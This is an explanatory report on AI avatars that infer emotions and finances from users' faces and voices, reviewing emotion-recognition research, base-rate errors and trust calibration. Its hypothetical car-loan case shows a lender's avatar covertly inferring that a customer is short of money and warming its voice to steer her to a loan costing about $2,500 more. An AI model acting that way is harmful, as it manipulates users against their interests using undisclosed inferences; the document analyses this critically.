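# Should AI avatars disclose what they infer from users' faces, voices and behaviour?

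## How an avatar gets from a face and a voice to a conclusion about the user

An AI avatar is a software agent that converses with people in real time through a synthetic voice and face or body. It differs from a text chatbot mainly in that the user talks to it over live audio or video and it answers aloud, with lips and eyes that move in time with the speech. Companies market avatars for customer support, shopping, banking, tutoring and healthcare.

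An avatar needs the user's words in order to answer, but its camera and microphone also pick up how long she waits before replying, whether her voice flattens and where she looks. Software can use these signals to infer things she never said, such as that she is bored, anxious or close to buying. People constantly make similar inferences about each other, but in a human conversation each person has a fair idea of what the other can see. A user facing an avatar doesn't, because its synthetic face doesn't show what the software measures, what it concludes or how the conclusion is used. How much of this the company behind the avatar should tell the user is an unsettled question of AI governance.

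### A loan, a pause and a new offer

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks the sales avatar on a lender's website about borrowing $24,000 for a car. The avatar proposes a five-year loan at 9 percent, or $498 a month, and shows the figures on the screen. The customer glances at the price, stays silent for two seconds and says "okay" in a low, flat voice. The system infers that she is hesitant and short of money. The avatar then proposes, in a warmer tone, seven years at the same rate, or $386 a month. The customer would pay $112 less each month but about $2,500 more in interest over the full loan.

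The microphone turns sound into a stream of numbers, and the camera supplies images. How much detail they capture depends on the product. Google's developer interface for its live models takes sound at 16,000 samples a second but video at only one image a second, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview*. At that rate, a glance that lasts four-tenths of a second has a 40% chance of appearing in an image. A lender that wanted to detect such glances reliably would have to run separate gaze-tracking software on the full video.

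Software then reduces the stream to measurements, which engineers call features. It can compute the angle of the head, the direction of gaze and the strength of a smile from the images, and pitch, loudness, pace and the length of silences from the sound. For this customer, it might record that her gaze was on the price for 0.4 seconds, that she was silent for 2.1 seconds and that her pitch was below her average so far. Each measurement is a signal, a record of something the sensors picked up. A signal can be wrong, as when a gaze tracker misplaces the eyes, but a person could check it against the recording.

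"Hesitant" is an inference, a conclusion about the user that goes beyond what she said or what the sensors recorded. "Short of money" goes further, since it concerns her bank balance, which no camera can record. Both inferences could be wrong, because she may have paused to do the arithmetic and looked at the price because it was the largest number on the screen. The usual term for identifying or inferring emotions or intentions is emotion recognition, which would cover "hesitant" but not "short of money", though the guess about money could do her more harm.

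Both guesses enter the system's user model, the set of inferences it holds about one user. A user model can be an explicit record, with fields for mood and budget, or it can exist only implicitly in the internal activity of a neural network.

A language model writes the reply using the transcript, the lender's prewritten instructions and whatever the earlier stages passed along. It may also call other software, here the lender's pricing system, for a new quote. At this stage the system acts on the inference, and the lender decides how. When a customer is labelled "hesitant", an avatar could explain the terms again, suggest that she sleep on it or pass her to a human colleague, but this lender chose to have it offer the longer loan.

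Speech synthesis and animation software turn the text into a voice and a moving face. The system can use the inference here too, by making the voice warmer, just as it used it to choose the new offer. The customer will find the change in tone harder to notice.

Then she reacts, and the microphone and camera pick up the reaction. If her voice lifts when she hears $386, that new signal appears to confirm that she was short of money. But a lower monthly figure would please a rich customer too. In this way, an avatar that acts on an inference can cause reactions that seem to support it.

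Engineers have two main ways of building the sequence, and the choice affects what anyone could later disclose. *A developer's guide to Gemini Live API in Vertex AI* (Saboo and Akil, 2025) describes the older design, in which one program transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript and another program reads the answer aloud. The transcript of "okay" doesn't record pitch, so this system can respond to the customer's tone only if separate software measures it and passes on the result, typically as a label. An engineer can log that label and, in principle, show it to her. The newer design feeds raw sound into a single model that produces sound in return. Tone then reaches the model directly and can shape the answer without the system creating an explicit emotion label.

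### Four things a company could tell the user

An inference can also outlast the signal it came from. MorphCast (2025), a company that sells emotion-detecting software, says in its data policy for video meetings that the software holds video frames in memory for less than 200 milliseconds and then discards them. From each frame it derives scores for valence (how pleasant a feeling is), arousal (how intense it is) and particular emotions, and it stores those scores on the participant's own device. The meeting's host can save a report of averages and trends for up to 24 hours. A company can therefore truthfully say that it keeps no pictures of people's faces, even though conclusions drawn from those faces remain.

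So a user who has been given an assurance about signals still doesn't know what the avatar infers from them, and even if she learns of an inference, she doesn't know how it is used. The table separates four disclosures the lender could make to its customer.

| Kind of disclosure | What the company tells the user | In the car-loan conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of operation | That the system infers things about her | "This avatar draws conclusions about you from your face and voice." |
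| Category disclosure | Which kinds of things it infers | "It estimates your mood and your budget." |
| Content disclosure | The particular conclusion about her | "It has concluded that you are hesitant and short of money." |
| Use disclosure | What the system did differently because of an inference, and for whose benefit | "Because of that conclusion, it offered you seven years instead of five. You pay less each month, and we earn about $2,500 more." |

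The lender could put notice of operation and category disclosure in its terms, before the conversation starts. Content and use disclosure have to wait until the conversation is under way, because until then there is nothing to disclose. They are also harder to engineer, because content disclosure needs a conclusion that a person can read, and use disclosure needs some record of what the offer would have been without that conclusion.

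A company can also disclose one of these and withhold another. The lender might disclose the conclusion "hesitant" but not the longer loan, or it might say the offer changed "based on our conversation" without mentioning the guess about her money.

### Ellie, the interviewer that looked for distress

Research on avatars that sense the user goes back well over a decade. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the best-documented examples, Ellie, a virtual woman who interviews people for 15 to 25 minutes about their sleep, moods and families. The team worked mainly at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA and the Army. They wanted to give clinicians measurements of behaviour that correlates with depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, to use alongside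 the usual questionnaires.

To decide what to measure, the team recorded 120 interviews between people, reviewed the clinical literature and asked trained clinicians which behaviours they would use to make a diagnosis. They prioritised behaviours that were informative and feasible to automate. A clinician might notice how a patient is groomed, for example, but software of the time could hardly quantify it. In a further 140 interviews, two unseen human operators controlled Ellie, one choosing her words and the other her gestures. Participants who scored positive for depression varied their head movements less in these sessions, and their faces were less expressive on average. Another 91 people talked to the fully automatic version.

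The system used ordinary equipment: webcams, a Microsoft Kinect sensor and a microphone (Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues, 2016). Its software could track head position, gaze direction, smile intensity, the dynamics of speech, and expressions such as anger, disgust and joy, although only some of the trackers ran in the 2014 trial. Morency, Stratou and colleagues write in *SimSensei Demonstration* that the sensing was used both to understand the person's behaviour and to run the interaction. Smile intensity served both purposes, since it was a possible indicator of depression and could also cue Ellie to smile back.

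Ellie had about 100 fixed utterances, 60 of them main questions, and the rules for her follow-ups depended on what the person said and how long they spoke. To score an answer, the system looked up each word in a sentiment dictionary and subtracted its negative score from its positive score, averaging over all the word's entries. It then averaged the scores of the words and labelled the answer positive or negative if the mean passed a threshold. The system treated answers that had fewer than three words or contained an explicit negation as neutral.

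DeVault and colleagues print a sample exchange that shows how limited this could be. Ellie asks how a participant has been feeling, and the participant replies, "Not good at all". Under the rule on negation, that reply would count as neutral. Ellie asks to hear more only because the answer lasted less than four seconds. The participant then gives a long account of prison, responsibility and regret. Its words score as negative, and Ellie says, "I'm sorry".

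During the interview, the system used what it sensed in the user's face and voice only to guide the avatar's nods and smiles. The cues were not always good enough to support more, and the team judged a missing reaction less risky than an inappropriate one. The sensing mainly produced summary statistics for the clinician, which were available when the interview ended.

Participants' answers afterwards were consistent with this. Only 27.5 percent of those who met the automatic Ellie agreed that she could sense their nonverbal behaviour, while 87.9 percent agreed they were willing to share information with her. The question about sensing measured an impression of Ellie's manner, so a participant could know that a camera was running and still find her unresponsive. Even so, the gap is a reason not to rely on an avatar's manner to show people what is being measured, since a system can measure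 a great deal and react to very little of it.

Abrams (2014) reported for the university, in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, that people disclose personal information more readily to a virtual human than to a real one, largely because a computer does not look down on them. An avatar that gets people to talk more also collects more material for inference. Ellie's designers wanted that material to improve diagnosis. The car lender, whose interests differ from the customer's, would gain from the same effect.

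### What Google and Nuance Labs have released

Google released Live Avatar on 24 September 2026 as an addition to its conversational model Gemini 3.8 Live. Only subscribers to Gemini Enterprise, Google's business product, can use it. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe its output as giving the model a near real-time visual presence. According to McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human*, the avatar matches its lips and expressions to speech in 97 languages and can fetch data or complete a task while it talks, such as checking a guest into a hotel.

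Google Cloud lists sound, images and text as inputs. It also lists a feature called affective dialog, which "adapts response style and tone to match the user's input expression". An earlier guide, Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, says more directly that the model attempts to understand the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions and to respond to them. With Gemini 2.5, developers had to switch the feature on. A newer edition of the guide in Japanese, Google Cloud's *Gemini の機能を構成する*, limits that switch to 2.5 and says the instructions do not apply to 3.8 Live. Since Google still lists affective dialog among the features of 3.8 Live, it is most likely built in. Google says this explicitly about another feature, which controls when the model speaks, but not about affective dialog.

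Google's fullest account of the feature is about voice in the older model, Gemini 2.5. Saboo and Akil write that the model can interpret tone, emotion and pace from raw audio, and they describe a demonstration support agent that detects frustration or confusion and adjusts its tone. The agent can also issue a refund or transfer the customer to a person, and it uses the camera to inspect the item the customer wants to return. This is good evidence that Google has built voice-based emotional inference into its live models, but it is no evidence that Live Avatar infers emotions from a customer's face.

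A system can receive video of a user's face and get nothing useful from it. *VideoFDB*, by Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, tests live conversational agents on 237 clips of two people talking. NVIDIA, the chip company where most of the team works, published the agents' scores with and without video. The open-source model MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 3.40 overall on perception with video and 3.44 without it. Another, VITA-1.5, scored 1.76 with video and 2.00 without it. Neither model belongs to Google or Nuance Labs.

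Three former Apple researchers founded Nuance Labs, a Seattle company, in early 2025. It has raised $50 million to develop a single model that processes and generates conversational cues at the same time (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*). Such a model, which engineers call full-duplex, can listen while it speaks or nods. The company introduced its avatar Emma on 9 November 2026. Emma has the likeness of Courtney Goffney, a Californian actress and dancer whom Skinner interviewed in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. Adults in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada can talk to Emma in a web browser without an account, except for residents of Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Texas and Quebec. Skinner gives no reason for the exclusions.

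*Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026) lists reply timing, gaze as a turn-taking signal, and visual responses among the company's areas of work. Nuance Labs tested timing on 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations. On 89 percent of them, Emma's model matched the timing of the person who had originally answered, compared with 35 percent for the next closest system. This kind of timing requires signals from the user but no conclusion about her mood. Software can start a reply when it registers that she has looked up and fallen silent, without estimating why she stopped.

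The announcement also describes Emma's own "natural" emotions of joy, sadness and anger, which are modelled on how the actress listens, reacts and speaks. Displaying emotions is a separate ability from recognising them in users. Nuance Labs' slogan, "Bridging the emotional gap in artificial intelligence", hints that the software does more than display emotions, but does not specify what it senses. Other vendors are more explicit. Tavus offers developers settings for emotion recognition, and Soul Machines' undated *Data Retention Policy* lists users' emotions and facial expressions among the data stored. That list is a category disclosure, though it appears in a policy document rather than in the conversation.

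Nuance Labs does promise Emma's users that "You'll always know you're talking to an AI." The company says that she does not pass herself off as a person, and that it rejects prompts from developers who want any of its avatars to do so. The promise guards against a real deception, but it does not cover what an avatar infers about users. Even if the lender's avatar introduced itself as an AI in its first sentence, the customer would still not know that it was drawing conclusions about her, that one of them concerned her money, or that she was looking at a seven-year loan because of that conclusion.

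## How accurate the inferences are

Suppose the car-loan customer lowers her brow as she reads the price, and the avatar records "angry" in its user model. That entry could stand for three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest is that her brow lowered. A stronger claim is that people watching the video would say she looked angry, which researchers call perceived emotion. The strongest is that she is angry, which they call felt emotion. The software could be right about the first two claims and wrong about the third, since people also lower their brows when they do arithmetic.

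Software is most accurate at identifying facial movements, such as a lowered brow. Psychologists describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each one a number (lowering the brow is 4, wrinkling the nose is 9). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automatic coding is more than 90 percent accurate, judged against expert human coders, for posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83 percent. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* used such software to measure how faces changed during video calls, citing newer studies in which it agreed well with human coders. The researchers declined to treat those changes as evidence of what the callers felt.

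Even a sensor a few centimetres from the face can fail to get a usable reading. In *FRAME VR*, Sribabu, Rai and colleagues (2026) built a film for virtual reality headsets in which the next scene depends on how much the viewer wrinkles her nose and raises her upper lip. Across 36 viewers, the headset had a usable reading for only 51 of 108 choices, partly because some scenes left too little time to take one. The team also distinguished three things that a product designer might easily confuse: how much a face moves, how much disgust the viewer feels, and how much disgust she wants to feel.

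### What the training labels support

Models learn to infer emotions from labelled examples, so what their output can show depends on where the labels came from. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) reports that affective computing, the field that builds emotion-sensing software, commonly uses hired annotators who watch videos of people and rate the emotion in their behaviour. A model trained this way learns to predict annotators' ratings. If it labels a customer "angry", its training supports at most the claim that an annotator would probably have chosen that word.

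Other labels are based on posed expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used images from four sources, and that those images mostly show posed expressions. For some of the collections, the photographer told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion. To produce disgust, they had to wrinkle their noses, part their lips and pull the lower lip down. They didn't have to feel disgusted, so a model that labels the picture "disgust" has identified the expression they were told to make. Dawel and colleagues argue that researchers can use such pictures to test how people respond to a face, but not whether anyone can tell what the person pictured felt.

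Labels for what a person felt have to come from that person, and they are scarce. They are also imperfect. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can be unaware of an emotion or lack the words for it. Bodily measurements can't replace these labels, because no known pattern reliably identifies a particular emotion. In anger, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. People's own reports are still the most direct evidence, and a company that wants to tell a user "you are angry" needs to have compared its software's inferences with such reports.

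### How often angry people scowl

Much emotion-reading software is based on the idea that certain emotions have characteristic facial expressions, such as a scowl for anger, a smile for happiness and a gasp for fear. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for six such pairs. They examined how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. In the largest analysis they cite, which covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in an average of 22 percent of emotional episodes. The figures for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 percent.

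Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 percent, and an essay republished as Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35 percent. The essay's figure includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl, and counting partial expressions can raise the rate considerably. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average rate of 13 percent across six emotions when counting only complete expressions, and 23 percent when including partial ones. At any of these rates, software that relies on scowls to detect anger will miss most of it.

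How often people scowl when they aren't angry matters just as much, but most studies never reported it. Barrett and colleagues note that people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Smiles are an unreliable sign of happiness too. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the eye-wrinkling smile that psychologists once took as a sign of genuine happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted that smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. An avatar with a friendly face gives its user a similar social reason to smile.

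Defenders of basic-emotion theory, which holds that a small set of emotions have typical expressions, interpret the same results differently. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between the strength of a reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, reply that this is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They add that the correlation would have been larger if the analysis had included in its main figures for happiness some relevant studies that it left out, such as those of amusement.

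Keltner and Cordaro give another reply in *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, a debate published by Emotion Researcher. They accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that the voice, gaze, head movements and touch also carry emotion. If they are right, an avatar with a camera and a microphone has more to work with than the scowl studies imply.

The defenders also have larger datasets than they used to. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average feeling viewers reported "with remarkable accuracy", but individual responses varied a great deal.

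That last detail does much to reconcile the two camps. The defenders are right that faces and feelings are linked, and a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence for a theory. But it means that differences in felt emotion account for only about 9 percent of the variation in expression. Averaging over many viewers also removes individual quirks, which an avatar can't do when it sees one customer glance once at a price. Neither side's evidence would justify inferring from a scowl that she is angry and telling her so.

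### What recent models get right

Recent models have become good at predicting which emotions observers will see in a face. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on fine-grained emotion in synthetic portraits. A model's written answers agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. When the model was instead asked a yes-or-no question about each emotion and scored on the probability it gave to "yes", it agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other. On 2,052 photographs of real people posing six expressions, the same change raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average. The synthetic portraits could test only perceived emotion, because they don't show real people with feelings to check against.

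Observers also disagree among themselves. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) examines this in DFEW, a collection of film clips labelled by human raters. A model can be marked wrong there for choosing an emotion that some of the raters also chose. A company's error rate may therefore look worse than it should, but a "correct" answer only matches the more common opinion about an actor's face.

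Face-reading models are less accurate when people aren't posing. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports tests of five such models on children. Their accuracy was 66 to 96 percent on posed studio photographs from the Radboud Faces Database, a collection in which the photographer dictated the muscle movements, and 49 to 64 percent on a more varied set of photographs. On video of spontaneous expressions, they did little better than chance. The models judged each frame separately and pooled the results, so a model that follows movement over time might do better.

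Models can sometimes classify spontaneous facial expressions with high accuracy. *Facial Emotion Learning with Text-Guided Multiview Fusion via Vision-Language Model* (2025) reports 92.68 percent accuracy on natural reactions from 41 people, but the model used three-dimensional recordings, which an ordinary webcam doesn't produce. The emotion labels in the dataset also correspond to the tasks that the experimenters set, so a participant who found a task meant to disgust people funny could still be labelled as disgusted.

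The most informative test for an avatar is one on speech, because it compares the same models' predictions with both observers' ratings and speakers' own ratings. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on part of a 237-hour collection of podcast speech that observers had rated for valence (pleasantness) and activation (excitement). They then ran the models on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards, and scored agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

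For activation, their audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, the scores were 0.42 and 0.26, and most of the models that worked from transcripts scored around 0.3 against the speakers. Human observers had no advantage, as their ratings agreed with the speakers' at −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence. Even a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would therefore have been almost useless for estimating how excited the speakers felt.

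The same audio model matched speakers' own ratings more closely on a second dataset, of acted conversations, scoring 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. But those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging themselves as observers.

The accuracy of valence estimates depended heavily on what people talked about. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model estimate how much each monologue mattered personally to the speaker. A language model's valence estimates agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 on the most significant material, but agreement was close to zero on the least significant. The car-loan customer gave the avatar one word, "okay", in a flat voice. The word is weak evidence of whether she is pleased, and a flat voice is mainly a cue to activation, which both the observers and the models failed to estimate. If she had explained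 that she was afraid of losing her home, the transcript would have been far better evidence than her pitch.

An avatar can base much of an inference on what it has just shown the user. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) tested models that predicted which emotions people saw in actors and which they felt themselves while watching. The emotion the actor intended was enough for the models to predict viewers' perceptions well. Gaze data helped more with viewers' own feelings, which were harder to predict. The lender's avatar might likewise infer that the customer is hesitant mainly because it has just quoted her $498 a month. It would then be wrong to tell her that the inference came from her face.

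General-purpose models can make such inferences without a dedicated emotion detector. *MME-Emotion* (2025), a benchmark of more than 6,000 video clips, found that the emotional skill of models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from their general understanding of images, sound and text, and that specialist models could reach comparable performance with extra training. Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, and none of these tests covers Google's Live Avatar or Nuance Labs' Emma. Newer systems are probably better at predicting how observers will judge someone's emotions, but the evidence from the monologues suggests that this alone won't make them much better at inferring what users feel.

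### Differences between people and cultures

An average score also doesn't show which people a system misreads most. *Mismatching Expressions* compares how autistic and non-autistic people move their faces when they express anger, happiness and sadness. The movements differ, and an autistic person's expression can look more or less intense depending on the part of the face. The researchers tracked points on the face instead of using emotion-detection software, partly because others had criticised its accuracy. They did not test whether such software misreads autistic people, but a model trained mostly on non-autistic faces would have had little chance to learn these differences.

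Findings on culture depend on whether researchers study the people who make expressions or the people who interpret them. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 articles and concluded that people produce expressions in largely universal ways, with some cultural variation. Cowen and colleagues (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020) applied machine learning to video of everyday life and found that sixteen kinds of expression tend to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as weddings or sporting competitions. This links expressions to occasions, but people at the same occasion can feel different emotions. The international study of reactions to videos also found broadly shared meanings, but many expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. A detector whose threshold suits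 American faces could therefore miss more expressions in Japan.

How people interpret faces varies more across cultures. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, 65 percent of Hadza participants in Tanzania labelled a scowling face with their word for anger, well above chance. But the same word was also their most characteristic label for a wrinkled nose, and for four of the six faces they didn't choose the expected label more often than chance. American participants chose the expected labels consistently. Barrett and colleagues describe a sharper disagreement, in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear as a threat. Since annotators supply most training labels, their culture can affect what a model infers even if people everywhere make much the same faces.

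Some systems compare each user with her own baseline, as the lender's software did with the customer's pitch. This accounts for some differences between people, such as how low their voices naturally are. *From seeing to showing* reports that even the same person responds to the same stimulus with different expressions on different occasions, so a baseline can't remove all the variation.

### What else the signals can reveal

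Cameras and microphones can supply evidence of much more than emotion, as two 2020 reviews by Jacob Kröger and colleagues show. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* lists age, ethnicity, body weight, drug use, fears and sexual preferences among the things that eye-tracking data may reveal. *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis* describes vocal cues to personality, intoxication, sleepiness and health, and notes that some speech patterns reflect socioeconomic status. Trying to infer from someone's voice that they are short of money is therefore not far-fetched. But the reviews collect results from many studies, often done under controlled conditions, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what a sales avatar can do through a laptop.

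Software can sometimes detect what people can't. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes two laboratory studies in which participants either felt pain from cold or faked it. Software distinguished real pain from faked pain by analysing their faces, with 85 percent accuracy in one study and 88 percent in the other. Human observers were right 55 and 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The second study had only 26 participants, and the software might not do as well on a video call. Still, the results suggest that users may not be able to judge what they are revealing by imagining what another person would notice.

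The link between depression and less varied head movement in Ellie's interviews was also a laboratory result, and it held only on average. Even a real difference between two groups can be a poor guide to any one person, because the groups may overlap heavily.

Identifying people is the clearest case of a sensitive inference that worked outside the laboratory. Vivek Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, used recordings of 55,541 people playing a game with their own headsets. After training on five minutes of movement per person, their model picked the right player out of the whole group 94 percent of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 73 percent of the time from 10 seconds. A webcam captures much less than a headset and two hand controllers, so these figures don't carry over to an avatar on a website. They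 are relevant to the concern that an avatar in virtual reality could recognise a returning user who had given no name. The researchers could check the model's answers because identity, unlike mood, has a definite right answer.

### Most of the people a detector flags may be fine

Financial distress can be checked too, at least in principle, from bank records or missed payments. Imagine that the lender tests a detector and finds that it catches 80 percent of customers in distress and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Imagine also that 5 percent of customers are in distress. Among 10,000 customers, the results would look like this:

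| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In financial distress | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not in financial distress | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged customers, 400, or about 30 percent, are in distress. Most of the flags are wrong because customers who are not in distress outnumber those who are by nineteen to one, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If *p* is the share of customers in distress, *s* the share of those whom the detector flags, and *f* the share of the rest whom it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged customer is in distress is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.296.

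The lender could advertise the detector as 89.5 percent accurate, since it classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 visitors correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 95 percent accurate. The share of flags that are right, 30 percent here, also depends on how many visitors are in distress. On an emergency-loan site where 30 percent of visitors were in distress, about 77 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. On the original site, the lender would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent before four out of five flags were right.

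Emotion tests often have a similar problem. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* uses photographs of posed faces in six categories, including anger, fear and disgust. People asking about a car loan are presumably angry much less often than the people in these photographs, so a larger share of the "angry" labels they get will be wrong.

A live avatar may also run the detector repeatedly. If it ran ten times in one conversation and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 65 percent of non-distressed customers at least once. Real mistakes about the same person would tend to repeat, which would lower that figure. The lender would still need to know the error rate for a whole conversation before it kept a flag in the customer's user model.

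### What a truthful disclosure could say

The content disclosure imagined earlier, "It has concluded that you are hesitant and short of money", would accurately report the software's conclusion without telling the customer how likely it is to be right. People tend to believe an emotion reading that a system shows them. A more careful message would separate the signal from the guess and include how often such guesses are right: "Your voice dropped and you paused before answering. From that, the system guessed that you may be short of money. Most customers it labels this way are not short of money."

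To write that last sentence honestly, the lender would have to check its labels against its own customers' finances. No such record exists for "hesitant." Unless the lender had asked customers how they felt, it could say at most that people who hear similar replies often describe the speaker as hesitant. If it hadn't tested that either, it should say that it doesn't know how often the label is right. To support a promise to tell users what they feel, a vendor would need users' own reports as well as observers' ratings.

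Because errors are likely, the customer has reason to want to know the specific conclusion drawn about her. She is the person best placed to correct it, and if the lender wrongly concludes that she is short of money, the longer loan could cost her about $2,500. She may not suspect from the conversation that anything is being inferred. In the study of the responsive film, each viewer watched three films, one of which could respond to the viewer's face. Only 4 of 35 viewers thought that any of the films had responded, and another 25 were unsure.

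Better software would reduce that problem but create another. The lender learns something about the 400 correctly flagged customers that they may have chosen not to mention, just as it is deciding what to offer them. Correcting the record would not help these customers, because the record is already right. They needed to know before the conversation that the avatar would estimate their finances, so that they could turn off the camera, type their answers or borrow elsewhere. Category disclosure would give them that chance, and the case for it grows stronger as the detector improves.

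## Does a humanlike presence make trust harder to calibrate?

When the avatar offers the car-loan customer a seven-year loan instead of a five-year one, she has to decide how far to rely on its advice. She can't inspect the software, so she will probably judge it partly by its voice and manner, as she would judge a person. The lender can give the avatar a warmer voice, a more attentive face and better timing without improving its advice. Customers might then follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice.

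### What calibrated trust is

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as taking the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. Either can occur without the other. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a borrower may doubt an adviser but still take the advice because they have nobody else to ask.

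Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds an agent's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both are harmful. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

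Calibration also depends on how finely a person's trust distinguishes between cases. In Lee and See's terms, trust has low resolution when someone trusts an excellent adviser only slightly more than a poor one, and high functional specificity when someone trusts an agent for one task but doubts it for another. The car-loan customer needs high functional specificity, because the avatar may calculate monthly payments perfectly and still be a bad guide to which loan she should take. Lee and See include both an agent's performance and its purpose among the things people need to know to trust it appropriately. The lender built this avatar to sell loans, and it shows the same friendly face when it calculates payments as when it promotes a loan.

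Some studies of "trust" in avatars and chatbots measure whether people like the agent, others measure how much people say they trust it, and others measure how often people follow its advice. To learn whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare how often people follow the agent's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Two agents that are right equally often

Imagine an avatar and a text agent that each answer 100 questions and get 70 of them right. Users respond as follows:

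| | Avatar | Text agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers followed | 60 of 70 (86%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Wrong answers followed | 27 of 30 (90%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All answers followed | 87 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Gap between right and wrong | −4 points | +46 points |

All 15 of the extra answers that users accepted from the avatar were wrong. A company that looked only at the third row would conclude that users trust the avatar more, and might count that as a success. An average score on a trust questionnaire wouldn't show the problem either, because it doesn't record which answers people believed.

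If every question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. In that case, the avatar's users decide correctly 63 times in 100, because they accept 60 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have made them right 70 times. The text agent's users are right 78 times, more often than the agent itself, because they catch 18 of its 30 mistakes.

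A design can cause this harm by making people more willing to accept any answer (response bias) or by making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity). Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory. The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of right answers that people follow, *F* is the share of wrong answers they follow, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. *d′* is 1.07 − (−0.25) = 1.32 for the text agent and 1.07 − 1.28 = −0.21 for the avatar, which is slightly worse than guessing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study that applied this method to chatbot politeness, using a difficult quiz in which the chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones.

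A general warning to be careful might make users reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. Users who can't tell good advice from bad need some way to check it.

### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

The largest experiments on humanlike design provide little evidence that it raises trust everywhere. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 3,500 people who chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the conversations covered everyday subjects such as food.

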